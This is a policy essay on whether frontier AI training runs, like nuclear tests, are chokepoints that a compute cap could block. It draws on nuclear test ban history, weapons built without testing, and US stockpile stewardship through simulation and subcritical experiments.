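# Nuclear Tests and Frontier AI Training Runs as Development Chokepoints

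## Nuclear tests, training runs and what makes a step a chokepoint

Governments have restrained nuclear weapons partly by restricting nuclear tests, the explosions that states set off to learn or show how a nuclear device performs. Some proposals for restraining artificial intelligence would similarly restrict training runs, the computations that produce AI models, through a compute cap, which bans every training run above a stated amount of computation. Miotti (2023) published an early draft of such a treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, borrowing principles from the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the 1993 convention against chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a much longer draft in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which names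 nuclear test bans among its precedents.

Scher and the co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they think it would probably lead to human extinction. Under their draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, restrict research into better training methods, and track AI chips. People could keep using existing models.

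A nuclear test ban forbids one step in developing a weapon and leaves the physics, the reactors and the existing arsenals in place. A compute cap likewise restricts one step in developing AI, the training run. Such a ban can stop a technology only if the step is a chokepoint, meaning that developers cannot avoid it and that blocking it blocks what comes after. If developers can get around the step, the ban may still hinder them considerably, but it will not stop them. The relevance of the nuclear precedent therefore depends on whether tests really were a chokepoint for nuclear weapons and whether training runs are one for AI.

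In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. A cap on training is one such tool. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests others, such as making companies spend a fixed share of their computing power on serving customers, or barring them from using their newest models for AI research. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, according to Hsiao's *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (2026).

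### Nuclear tests and the treaties that limit them

Nuclear weapons get their energy from the nuclei of atoms. In a simple fission bomb, heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium split and release particles that split other nuclei, in a chain reaction. In a thermonuclear weapon, a fission explosion sets off a second stage in which light nuclei fuse. The energy an explosion releases is its yield, usually measured in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy released by exploding 1,000 tons of TNT. The fission bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had a yield of about 15 kilotons. The largest thermonuclear weapon ever exploded, a Soviet device in 1961, had a yield of roughly 50,000 kilotons.

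States tested nuclear weapons for several reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a 2008 briefing for US legislators, lists the American ones. Most tests were for developing weapons. Others checked safety, explored the physics, gave confidence in the stockpile or certified a modified design. Testing also kept scientists and engineers in practice and showed adversaries that the deterrent was real. Only some of these purposes involve creating a weapon that would not otherwise exist, as a chokepoint argument requires.

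The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, between the United States and the Soviet Union, limits underground tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and the US Senate voted it down in 1999.

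Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty as the main precedent for the cap itself. They credit its 150-kiloton limit with having hindered, "at least somewhat," the development of bigger warheads, and they see a parallel in AI, where (as of mid-2025) more capable models took correspondingly larger training runs. They make less use of the 1963 treaty, citing it in a footnote to that passage and again where they consider bringing the biggest data centers under control before the smaller ones, much as the 1963 negotiators left out tests that were hard to detect. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft includes the 1974 treaty in its list of precedents but neither of the other two.

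Neither the 1963 treaty nor the 1974 one stopped testing, though. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff made an aggressive program of underground tests a condition of their support for the 1963 treaty. The two treaties are therefore decent evidence that rival powers can agree on a partial or numerical limit, but much weaker evidence that such a limit halts a technology. Scher and colleagues concede most of this, writing that their precedents show a mechanism is politically and practically feasible but don't guarantee that it will work for AI. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* says similar things "have been done before to some extent," but that this doesn't mean the proposed AI treaty would be routine.

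*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares the 1963 negotiations with a rule that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance, without making a claim about chokepoints. Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic." In Daley's view, arms control offers ways to think about inspection and uncertainty, but some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting parity, which the United States and China may not do in a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly.

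### Training runs, weights and compute

Frontier AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are enormous mathematical functions. A model's output for a given input depends on its weights, which are the numbers inside the function. ("Parameters" means nearly the same thing.) The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. Engineers set them through a training run, not by hand.

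A language model starts with random weights. In pretraining, the first and usually broadest stage of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text. The training program measures how far off the prediction was and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. This repeats over trillions of tokens and produces a model that is good at continuing text but not yet much good as an assistant. The next stage, post-training, includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Running the finished model, which is called inference, does not change the weights.

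A training run produces a file of model weights. For the top open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the file is about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), and fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Barnett also writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips to train but only a few to run. That difference largely explains why treaty drafters target training.

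The drafters measure a training run by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls this total a key determinant of what a large model can do. Compute is an imperfect proxy for capabilities, which Scher and colleagues would rather limit directly. But nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained, whereas a developer can calculate the compute in advance. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) found that compute thresholds recur across treaty proposals.

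For language models the usual estimate is a one-line formula:

compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The six is the number of arithmetic operations per weight for each token. To make a prediction about one token, the computer uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterward takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more.

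For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is six times the cap in the Scher draft. Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI developers have used widely, can do at most 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses for counting. At half that speed, a fairly realistic figure, a single H100 would need about 385 years for the run, and 5,000 of them would need four weeks.

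The formula works reasonably well for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model. The model uses only about 37 billion of its parameters on any one token, and only these active parameters count in the formula. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues give. This estimate covers only pretraining. Total training compute also includes post-training, which adds an amount that varies a lot from model to model.

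### Five questions to ask of a step

A nuclear test may not be the right counterpart to a training run. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) think the two technologies differ more than they resemble each other, but they find one useful similarity. Both need scarce physical inputs, which are enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb and advanced chips for a model. On that account, the nuclear bottleneck is the material, which a state must have before it can test a device. Comparing steps at such different points in development requires asking the same questions about each.

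1. Is the step necessary? If developers can leave it out and still end up with something that works, a ban costs them only what the step would have added.
2. Is it late? A ban on a late step leaves all the earlier work standing. A developer can go right up to the forbidden point, wait there, and finish quickly once the ban lapses or the developer decides to break it.
3. Is it a discrete event? Lawyers can name an event that has a clear beginning and end. Where an activity shades off into permitted work, they have to draw a line somewhere in the middle, and developers will then work right up to the line.
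4. Is it separate from making the product? Some steps only tell developers about a product they already hold, so that without the step they still hold it and are merely less sure of it. Other steps bring the product into being. Blocking one of those leaves developers with nothing, although anyone who got through it before the ban keeps the result.
5. Can something replace it, for whom, and with what loss? A substitute is another way to get all or part of what the blocked step would have supplied. It may be open to an old hand and closed to a beginner, and it may cost time, money, performance or confidence.

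Unnecessary steps are easy to confuse with replaceable ones. A developer can drop an unnecessary step without putting anything in its place, but can drop a replaceable step only by substituting something else.

A step can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Suppose a town council wants to keep a bakery's new wedding cake off the market, so it forbids the baker to cut into a trial cake and taste it. Tasting is a discrete event that comes late and is separate from making the cake, but it isn't necessary. An experienced baker can rely on the recipe and a thermometer and sell the cake untasted with little risk, while a beginner who does the same may sell something inedible. The ban therefore hinders beginners but has little effect on experts.

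The council could instead ban baking. No one can make a wedding cake without it, and a thermometer can't replace an oven. But this ban also has gaps. It doesn't cover cakes that are already baked. If it applies only above a certain size, the baker can make ten small cakes and stack them. And someone will eventually ask whether reheating yesterday's cake counts as baking.

Nuclear tests and training runs at first seem quite different on these questions. A nuclear test comes late, after a state has obtained the material and built a device, and it is discrete, since an explosion is over almost at once. Many people responsible for the weapons thought testing was necessary. Caspar Weinberger, a former US defense secretary, argued in the 1999 ratification debate that only testing could assure anyone that the weapons would work. Not everyone agreed, and states have built bombs without testing them.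 The Congressional Research Service records that by 2008 some people thought a comprehensive ban would do little to restrain weapons development, because technical advances let it continue without tests. A training run, by contrast, is the production step itself, in which the developer uses code, data and chips to make a model.

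## Judging whether a nuclear weapon can be built without a test

Whether a state can do without a nuclear test depends on what it would need the test for. Fetter (1992) sorted through the purposes of testing in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*, written for a volume on a comprehensive test ban that Norway's foreign ministry published. The physicist Richard Garwin did much the same in about 1997, in the Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing*.

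### What a test supplies

A test can help a weapons program in five ways. Designers find out whether a new concept works at all, and they find mistakes to correct in a particular design. Manufacturers check that production weapons perform as the prototype did. Officers and political leaders gain confidence in the arsenal, and foreign governments learn that it exists.

That last purpose explains a lot of the early history. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all tested as soon as they could. Fetter argues that all but the United States did so as much to announce their weapons as to check them, and that no treaty or accepted norm gave them a reason to hold back. Their early tests therefore don't show that a state must test to build a bomb. By 1992 a first test carried greater political and economic risks. Rivals would feel pressure to build weapons of their own, and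 Fetter expected that an Israeli test would bring economic boycotts and perhaps the loss of American aid.

Countries used far more tests to correct weapon designs than to announce them. According to the Arms Control Association article, the United States typically used about six tests to develop each new weapon model, and France reportedly used about 22.

Designers needed the corrections because their predictions could be badly wrong. Livermore, one of the American weapons laboratories, tested its first device, a new kind of fission design, in 1953 in a test named Ruth. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's own history records that the test failed, and a list compiled by Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group, puts the yields of Ruth and the test that followed it at about 0.2 kilotons each. In 1958 the laboratory tested a thermonuclear device, in a test named Sycamore, that was expected to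 yield 5,000 kilotons but yielded 92. That October the fission stage of a warhead for submarine missiles yielded 0.115 kilotons instead of the expected 5 to 10, and a second attempt four days later yielded 4.9. Few people knew more about designing such weapons than Livermore's designers, yet without the tests they might have put some of these failed designs on missiles.

Tests were much less useful for finding faults in weapons already in service. Fetter counts only one case in which a nuclear test revealed such a fault in the American stockpile. In the other cases, the laboratories already suspected a problem and used tests to assess it. Two-thirds of the problems were design errors, all of which the laboratories found and resolved within four years of first production. So even a tested design could go into production with errors.

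### From gun-type bombs to thermonuclear weapons

Without a test, a designer can be much more confident in some types of nuclear weapon than in others. Garwin ranks the types by how confident a state with no nuclear weapons could be in each if it never tested.

| Type of weapon | How it works, in general terms | Confidence without a test |
|---|---|---|
| Gun-type fission | Fires one piece of uranium into another | Reasonable |
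| First-generation implosion | Squeezes uranium or plutonium with explosives | Somewhat less, and harder to build |
| Advanced implosion | Does the same with less nuclear material | Lower |
| Boosted fission | Adds a little fusion fuel to raise the fission yield | Lower still |
| Two-stage thermonuclear | Uses a fission explosion to set off a fusion stage | Very little |

Experts disagree somewhat about whether the simpler types need a test. Fetter thinks a state could have high confidence in a first-generation device without exploding one, thanks to computers, better nuclear data and thorough non-nuclear testing. The US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) similarly concluded that a country with no testing experience and only a modest industrial base could confidently build and deploy a single-stage, unboosted weapon if it had enough uranium or plutonium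 of the right kind.

Garwin is more cautious about implosion weapons. He says a state could build one without a test, but "real organizations of real people would not have much confidence" in a stockpile of them. His doubt is about institutions as much as physics. A calculation may satisfy a physicist without convincing a general to rely on the weapon in a war, so Garwin doesn't flatly contradict the other two.

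The committee describes the weapons that a beginner can trust without a test as simple, bulky and relatively inefficient. A state that wants a weapon light enough for a missile, or more weapons from the same stock of plutonium, needs a more demanding design. Garwin points out that using much less nuclear material in each weapon would let a state build more of them but leave it unsure whether any worked.

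The sources agree about advanced weapons. The National Research Council committee found that states new to two-stage thermonuclear weapons could not have confidence in modern ones without tests of several kilotons. Russia and China, which have long testing records, could modify designs within the range of what they had already tested, but even they would probably need several such tests before deploying a new type of strategic weapon outside that range. Testing experience therefore lets a state build more advanced weapons without further tests, but only if they are close to what it has already tested.

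### Bombs that no one tested first

The uranium gun-type bomb dropped on Hiroshima is the oldest example of a nuclear weapon used without a full test. Carr (2020), in *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?*, explains that scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory had tested every component and run experiments that convinced them an explosive reaction would follow. Carr, the laboratory's senior historian, calls success a mathematical certainty. That is strong language, but the decision to use the bomb shows that people at the time were willing to rely on the design. A full test was also impractical because there was no spare nuclear material, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs*.

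Los Alamos was willing to skip a test of its simpler bomb, but not of the more complicated plutonium implosion design. It tested that design in New Mexico in July 1945, before the United States dropped a bomb of the same type on Nagasaki. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the test, wrote that nobody wanted the first trial to take place over enemy territory, where a dud might have given Japan a large amount of recoverable material.

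South Africa is the best-documented case of a country building a whole arsenal without a nuclear test. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) is by the only member of the 1993 international inspection team cleared to examine the weapon designs. The country built one demonstration device and five complete weapons, all gun-type, and left another unfinished. It expected yields of 14 to 19 kilotons.

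South Africa had planned to test a nuclear weapon. Barletta and Ellington (1999) record in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that engineers prepared two shafts in the Kalahari Desert and planned a rehearsal without weapon-grade uranium for August 1977 and a nuclear explosion for 1978. A Soviet satellite spotted the site, and South Africa abandoned it under international pressure. The weapons program continued for another 12 years. In 1993 President F. W. de Klerk said the country had never conducted a secret test.

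South Africa still had difficulty building nuclear weapons without a test. Armscor, the state arms manufacturer, later judged that it could not be adequately sure the demonstration device would explode when intended, or that it would not explode by accident. According to Kelley, a serious safety defect also left the program without a usable weapon from 1982 to 1988. But the defect was mechanical, and most of the usable weapons came in 1988 and 1989, still without a nuclear test. South Africa later dismantled them, so there is no way to know how well they would have worked.

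The evidence about Israel is much weaker. Carl Robichaud writes in the magazine Asterisk that Israel secretly built a bomb in 1967 and kept the matter ambiguous. Fetter cites reports that Israel later developed advanced weapons without any known test. Most of these reports rely on details from Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona reactor. If the reports are right, Israel's weapons went well beyond the simple designs that other states have built without testing.

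Two other reports make the Israeli case harder to use as evidence, because Israel may have relied on another country's test results or hidden a test of its own rather than done without tests. France reportedly shared data from its first nuclear test with Israeli scientists. In September 1979, an American satellite detected a double flash near southern Africa that looked like a nuclear explosion of 2 to 4 kilotons. A White House panel concluded that it probably wasn't one, but the Central Intelligence Agency and several laboratories disagreed. People suspected South Africa, Israel or both together. Barletta and Ellington's chronology counts against a purely South African test, because South Africa had not yet produced enough weapon-grade uranium for a complete device.

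Sweden, which is sometimes added to the list, never built a bomb. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter 2019) describes a program that aimed to build 100 tactical weapons. Sweden's defense research agency concluded in 1955 that a weapon was technically feasible if the country could get plutonium, and by 1958 scientists were confident that they could build one. Fetter cites a Swedish press report that the designers were highly confident in their bomb without a test. When Sweden renounced nuclear weapons in 1968, it still lacked a plant to extract plutonium, a supply of heavy water for its reactors and a finished means of delivery. *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter 2010) estimates that it could have produced weapons within a few years. The case suggests that the designers' main shortage was material.

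Pakistan's nuclear status was similarly uncertain for years. Fetter called it "widely credited with a nuclear capability" in 1992, and Garwin listed it with Israel among the states thought to have weapons, or components ready to assemble, that had not considered a test to be in their interest. Neither writer had official confirmation. Pakistan tested in May 1998, within weeks of Indian tests. Fetter had predicted that a less technically advanced country such as Pakistan would be more likely than Israel to check its calculations with an explosion, but the timing suggests that rivalry with India mattered at least as much.

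North Korea tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017. The National Research Council committee, writing after the first two tests, cited North Korea as a state that wanted to demonstrate for political purposes that it had nuclear weapons. It also observed that India, Pakistan and perhaps North Korea had developed militarily significant capabilities with only a few tests each, and hadn't tried to hide those tests. Their test records can't show whether these states would have developed the same capabilities without testing.

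The record of nuclear weapons built without a test is narrower than a list of countries suggests. The well-documented untested weapons, the Hiroshima bomb and South Africa's bombs, were uranium gun-type designs. The public case that an implosion weapon can be built without a test depends mainly on expert judgment, some unconfirmed reports and one unusual experiment in California.

### The Nth Country Experiment

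In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory set out to learn how far a country could get toward a nuclear weapon using only public information. American analysts called the spread of nuclear weapons the "Nth country problem," with N standing for whichever state came next. Livermore gave the job to two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, has published the project's surviving papers.

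The participants could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified computing and technical help, but they had to conscientiously avoid classified information. They could communicate with the committee that oversaw them only in writing, so that a colleague's facial expression would not reveal that they were close to a solution. Their assignment was a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that, even in small numbers, would significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations.

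A uranium gun-type bomb would have taken the physicists much less time to design, but they chose plutonium implosion because they thought it had more potential for later development and because it was a more interesting problem. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a real government might care less about scientific interest and more about quick results. The physicists had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. The design underwent a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, but nobody built the device.

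Dobson and his colleagues considered their final design credible without a real test. For more advanced weapons, however, they saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing."

The quality of the fission design is still unclear. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, re-examined the uncensored parts of the reviewers' critique. Livermore's calculations, made with computer programs that the three physicists did not have, differed from some of the physicists' figures, and the reviewers thought that confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. However, Dobson told a journalist decades later that James Frank, the experienced weapon designer who edited the project's report, had told the physicists that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang," of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein finds this recollection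 too vague to settle the question and suspects a yield of a few kilotons at most.

The experiment is decent evidence that very able physicists in the 1960s could work out a detailed implosion design from open sources and believe it would work, but poor evidence that the bomb would have worked as they expected. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and rated these three in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates. They also didn't have to make the plutonium, which was the main expense in the project's cost estimate. Their pessimism about thermonuclear weapons is better supported, since Garwin and the National Research Council committee reached the same conclusion decades later with far more information.

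### Reliability and confidence

The young physicists trusted their bomb design, but the reviewers did not. Fetter distinguishes between a weapon's reliability and confidence in it. Reliability is how the weapon would actually perform, which a state could measure as precisely as it liked by exploding enough copies. Confidence is what the people responsible for the weapon believe about its reliability. They can be sure of a weapon that would fail or lose faith in one that would work.

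Tests raise confidence in a weapon, but it takes a great many to measure its reliability precisely. If a design works nine times out of ten, six tests in a row will all succeed about 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶). Six straight successes therefore don't show whether the weapon works 90 percent of the time or 99 percent. Even the United States, which typically tested each model about six times, had to base much of its confidence on inspection, calculation and the designers' reputation.

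Deterrence depends mostly on whether an adversary believes that a bomb will work. As Fetter notes, whether it actually works would become clear only if deterrence failed. South Africa built its arsenal without a test and planned to use one as a message to other countries. If the country came under serious threat, its leaders would first tell powers such as the United States about the weapons privately. If no help came, they might explode one underground as a public demonstration. Armscor went back to one of the Kalahari shafts in 1988 to make sure that this was still possible.

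How much confidence a state needs in an untested design also depends on what it already has. A state with no bomb may find a weapon that will probably work very attractive, because its alternative is nothing. A state with hundreds of proven warheads would compare the design with those, and Garwin argues that untested new designs are poor substitutes for existing types in which their owners have high confidence. A test ban therefore constrains established nuclear powers more than states seeking their first bomb, even without considering the harder physics of the weapons the established powers might want next.

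States building their first nuclear weapon may still want proof that it works. Fetter wondered whether Iraq's military leaders would have trusted their scientists' word that a bomb would work or demanded a test. The National Research Council committee judged that less experienced states were the most likely to find even a single test of several kilotons worthwhile. Fetter also raised the possibility that scientists become more confident when they never run an experiment that could prove them wrong.

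### Designs that someone else has tested

The information a state gains from testing can reach other states. The National Research Council committee noted that a state could get beyond a rudimentary fission weapon without any tests of its own if someone gave it a tested design. The recipient would not have to find out whether the concept works or repeat the failures along the way, because another state had already done that work. The committee did not develop the point further, and its study did not cover espionage or transfer.

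A country could plausibly build a nuclear weapon without a test by using a design obtained from someone else. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, built a network of suppliers for Pakistan's nuclear program and later used it to sell to others. According to Kelley, Khan supplied Libya with drawings and instructions for a nuclear explosive device, but Libya never produced a bomb from them.

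Blueprints do not contain all the knowledge needed to build a weapon. When Frank introduced the Nth Country briefings, he allowed that stolen official blueprints might convey some basic facts, but said that most technical people would find knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer. Garwin warns the established powers against changing the materials or manufacturing processes of parts that they can no longer test. A recipient of the blueprints with different factories and suppliers might have to make such changes, and each one would move the weapon further from the tested design.

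A state can also save a tested design for its own later use, so a test ban that comes after such preparations blocks less than it seems to. France used its final series of tests, in 1995, to validate what it calls a "robust warhead" concept. According to its 2008 defense white paper, which the committee quotes, new warheads would follow this concept because France could not guarantee identical copies of the old ones without tests.

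### The five questions applied to nuclear tests

A state can build a first, simple fission bomb without a test, at least if it is a gun-type design. A new thermonuclear design needs a test in practice, because a state might assemble the weapon without one but would have little reason to rely on it.

How late the test comes also depends on the weapon. A beginner tests at the end, so nearly all of the work can still be done under a test ban, as it was in South Africa. A team developing an advanced warhead tests repeatedly and revises the design between tests, so a ban interrupts its work midway and prevents the corrections that later versions depend on.

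A nuclear test is a discrete event, although negotiators must settle how small an explosion counts as a test. Testing is also separate from making the weapons. A test destroys the device it examines and leaves the rest of the arsenal physically unchanged, so a ban limits what a state can learn about its weapons.

Instead of testing, an established nuclear power can draw on its old test results, supplemented by inspection and simulation. A newcomer can settle for a crude design or try to obtain one that has already been tested. Neither has a good substitute for a test if the design differs greatly from anything tested before.

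The need to test is a weak barrier to a first bomb, because uranium or plutonium is harder to get, but a strong barrier to new advanced designs. That barrier applies only to the warhead, so a state that cannot test can still put an old warhead on a more accurate missile or a quieter submarine. The United States designed a custom warhead for nearly every new missile or bomber weapon, yet Fetter argues that almost all of the weapons deployed in the two decades before 1992 could have carried warheads already in the stockpile.

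## Judging how far simulation and subcritical experiments replace tests

The United States has maintained a large nuclear arsenal for more than three decades without explosive tests. The last American test took place on September 23, 1992, according to NNSS, the organization that runs the old Nevada test site. Congress passed a moratorium that year, and in 1993 President Clinton set up the stockpile stewardship program to maintain the weapons without tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, runs the program, using inspection, remanufacture, simulation and laboratory experiments. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) explains that the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of the nuclear forces must also assess the arsenal every year.

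### What each method can show

A test shows whether everything in a weapon works together. The methods that took over each answer a narrower question.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and remanufacture | Whether parts have corroded, warped or worn out | Whether a small change in a nuclear part spoils the explosion |
| Computer simulation | How a flaw should affect the explosion | Whether the program has the physics right |
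| X-ray imaging of non-nuclear implosions | Whether a stand-in for the plutonium moves as designed | How real plutonium behaves |
| Subcritical experiments | How real plutonium responds to explosives | What happens once a chain reaction sustains itself |
| Laser fusion | How matter behaves at the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion | How a full-size weapon performs |

Inspection is arguably the most important of these methods. When Garwin described the program for the Arms Control Association in about 1997, technicians brought back 11 weapons of each type every year, X-rayed them and took them apart. Technicians can separately test most of the roughly 4,000 parts in a typical weapon. Crews can also drop a bomb or launch a missile with an inert warhead to test everything up to the explosion, so only the nuclear parts can't be fully checked.

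Factories then replace worn parts, some after about 20 years and others after 40. Tritium, a form of hydrogen used in many warheads, has a half-life of 12.3 years, so crews must replenish it regularly. A country could also replace every critical part on a fixed schedule, without waiting for signs of wear. Garwin considers this reasonable for a country that can afford it, as long as managers prevent changes to the parts that nobody can test. It requires a working factory but much less advanced science.

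When inspectors find a flaw in a nuclear part, they use simulation to judge whether it matters. Garwin illustrates why this takes so much computing power. To simulate a perfect sphere, a program might track 1,000 points along its radius. A weapon shaped like an American football needs about a million points. A crack or a warped joint breaks that symmetry, so the program has to work in three dimensions and track about a billion. The computers planned in the 1990s could do trillions of operations a second, and El Capitan, the current machine at the Livermore laboratory, can do more than a million trillion. The added speed solves the equations faster but doesn't correct errors in them.

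Experiments help check the equations. In a hydrodynamic experiment, engineers replace the plutonium with a similar material that cannot sustain a chain reaction, then set off the explosives around it. The pressure makes the material flow like a liquid while the engineers photograph it from outside with very short X-ray pulses. Los Alamos does this at its DARHT facility, which takes pictures from two directions. All the nuclear powers use the technique.

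Subcritical experiments use real plutonium. Each plutonium nucleus that splits releases about three neutrons, and scientists arrange the experiment so that on average fewer than one of them splits another nucleus. Any reaction therefore dies out without a nuclear yield. The United States had carried out 34 of these experiments by August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, and NNSA planned to reach three a year by the end of the decade. They take place in tunnels under the Nevada desert, where NNSA is installing better equipment, including a large X-ray machine. *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, estimates that the three construction projects will cost about $3.3 billion and finish between fiscal years 2030 and 2033.

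None of this reaches the conditions of a nuclear explosion, but lasers can, on a tiny scale. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore fires lasers at a small enclosure holding a pellet of fusion fuel. It was the first facility where fusion released more energy than the lasers delivered. The energy released is still very small by the standards of weapons. Planners hoped for as much as 100 megajoules, equal to about 25 kilograms of high explosive, or one forty-thousandth of a kiloton. GAO reports that refurbishing the laser will cost an estimated $302 million through about 2031, with another $118 million for the Z machine at Sandia National Laboratories, which produces similar conditions with electrical pulses.

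In the 1990s, Garwin doubted that the laser would contribute much to maintaining existing warheads. He thought much of its relevance to weapons was in keeping experts in practice in case the test ban collapsed. He also worried that new facilities would draw money and talented people away from inspection.

NNSA wants to spend about a sixth of its weapons budget on experiments and simulation. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $27.4 billion, of which about $4.6 billion would go to research, technology and engineering. That includes $910 million for simulation and $914 million for laser fusion and related work. Most of the rest of the $27.4 billion is for warheads and factories. Congress may not provide it all, since a House committee proposed $5.4 billion less for weapons than the agency requested, according to the Congressional Research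 Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

### Why the old tests still matter

A simulation program combines well-understood equations with approximations. To check whether the approximations are good enough, physicists simulate a nuclear test from before 1992 and compare the program's prediction with the measurements. If the program reproduces the results of many different tests, they have good reason to trust what it predicts about a corroded part in a similar weapon. If it fails, new experiments can help show which piece of the physics is wrong.

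The Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) explains that the laboratories also use supercomputers to compare new data from subcritical experiments with data from the old nuclear tests. These experiments end before a self-sustaining chain reaction begins, and the laser reproduces only a tiny part of what follows. Only the old tests provide direct measurements of a real weapon's full explosion.

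Scientists check weapon simulations against data from past tests, so some countries have far better substitutes for testing than others. The United States counts 1,054 tests of its own, more than half of all nuclear explosions in history. China is known to have carried out 45, and North Korea six. American scientists can therefore check a simulation against many kinds of weapon, including some that failed, while North Korean scientists have very little test data to use.

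A newcomer that has conducted no tests is even worse off. It can buy computers, and it can set off explosives around a stand-in for plutonium and photograph what happens. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids such experiments to states that joined without nuclear weapons, but a state secretly building a bomb is already breaking the treaty. The newcomer could learn from these methods whether an implosion is reasonably even, which is useful for a first, simple bomb, but not whether its simulations correctly predict a nuclear explosion. Garwin thought that developing substantially new designs this way would be harder for the other nuclear powers than for the United States, and virtually impossible for states with little experience and no facilities.

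Simulation can therefore replace tests only for a country that has already tested a lot, so a test ban hinders countries less the more they tested before it began.

### Staying close to a tested design

In 2012 the National Research Council committee found that the five recognized nuclear powers had all maintained their weapons programs without testing. It judged that all five, including Russia and China, could probably modify weapons within the range of designs they had tested.

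That range leaves room for many new weapons. The committee thought that Russia could almost certainly field new low-yield battlefield weapons based on old designs, and that the United States could very probably respond in kind, both without testing. A weapon can serve a new military purpose while using familiar physics. Los Alamos National Laboratory says that subcritical experiments have also given its scientists data for evaluating new designs, as well as information about aging and safety.

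France chose its "robust warhead" concept for a new air-launched cruise missile, which entered service in 2009. France has dismantled its test site and supports its arsenal with fast computers, an X-ray machine for photographing implosions and a large laser, in a program that largely repeats the American one on a smaller scale.

In 2007, the United States had to choose between competing designs from Livermore and Los Alamos for the Reliable Replacement Warhead. NNSA wanted a warhead that was easier to manufacture than the Cold War models, had a wider margin for error, and could be certified without a test. Livermore's design was closely related to a device the lab had already tested, while the Los Alamos design had no equally close relative in the test record. NNSA chose Livermore's, mainly because it was more confident that it could certify that design without a test.

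JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the program later in 2007 and found that certification of even that design was not yet assured. Congress then refused NNSA's request for money to continue, and the Obama administration ended the program in 2009. No one ever built the warhead, so we cannot know whether the laboratories would eventually have certified it. Still, when weapons officials had to pick a design they could not test, they picked the one with the closest tested relative, which is good evidence of how they judge untested designs.

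NNSA is following the same principle with its newer warheads. The W87-1, for land-based missiles, is a modification of the existing W87. The W93, for submarine missiles, is a newer design, but NNSA has said that its main nuclear parts will be based on designs the United States already deploys or has tested. NNSA has also said that certifying the W93 will not require a nuclear test. The agency planned to begin full development of the warhead in fiscal 2027 and asked for $1.1 billion for it. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts worry new warheads will lead to demands for testing anyway. That worry seems reasonable, since a laboratory that runs into trouble late in development would be under pressure to resolve it with a nuclear test.

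### Whether confidence decays

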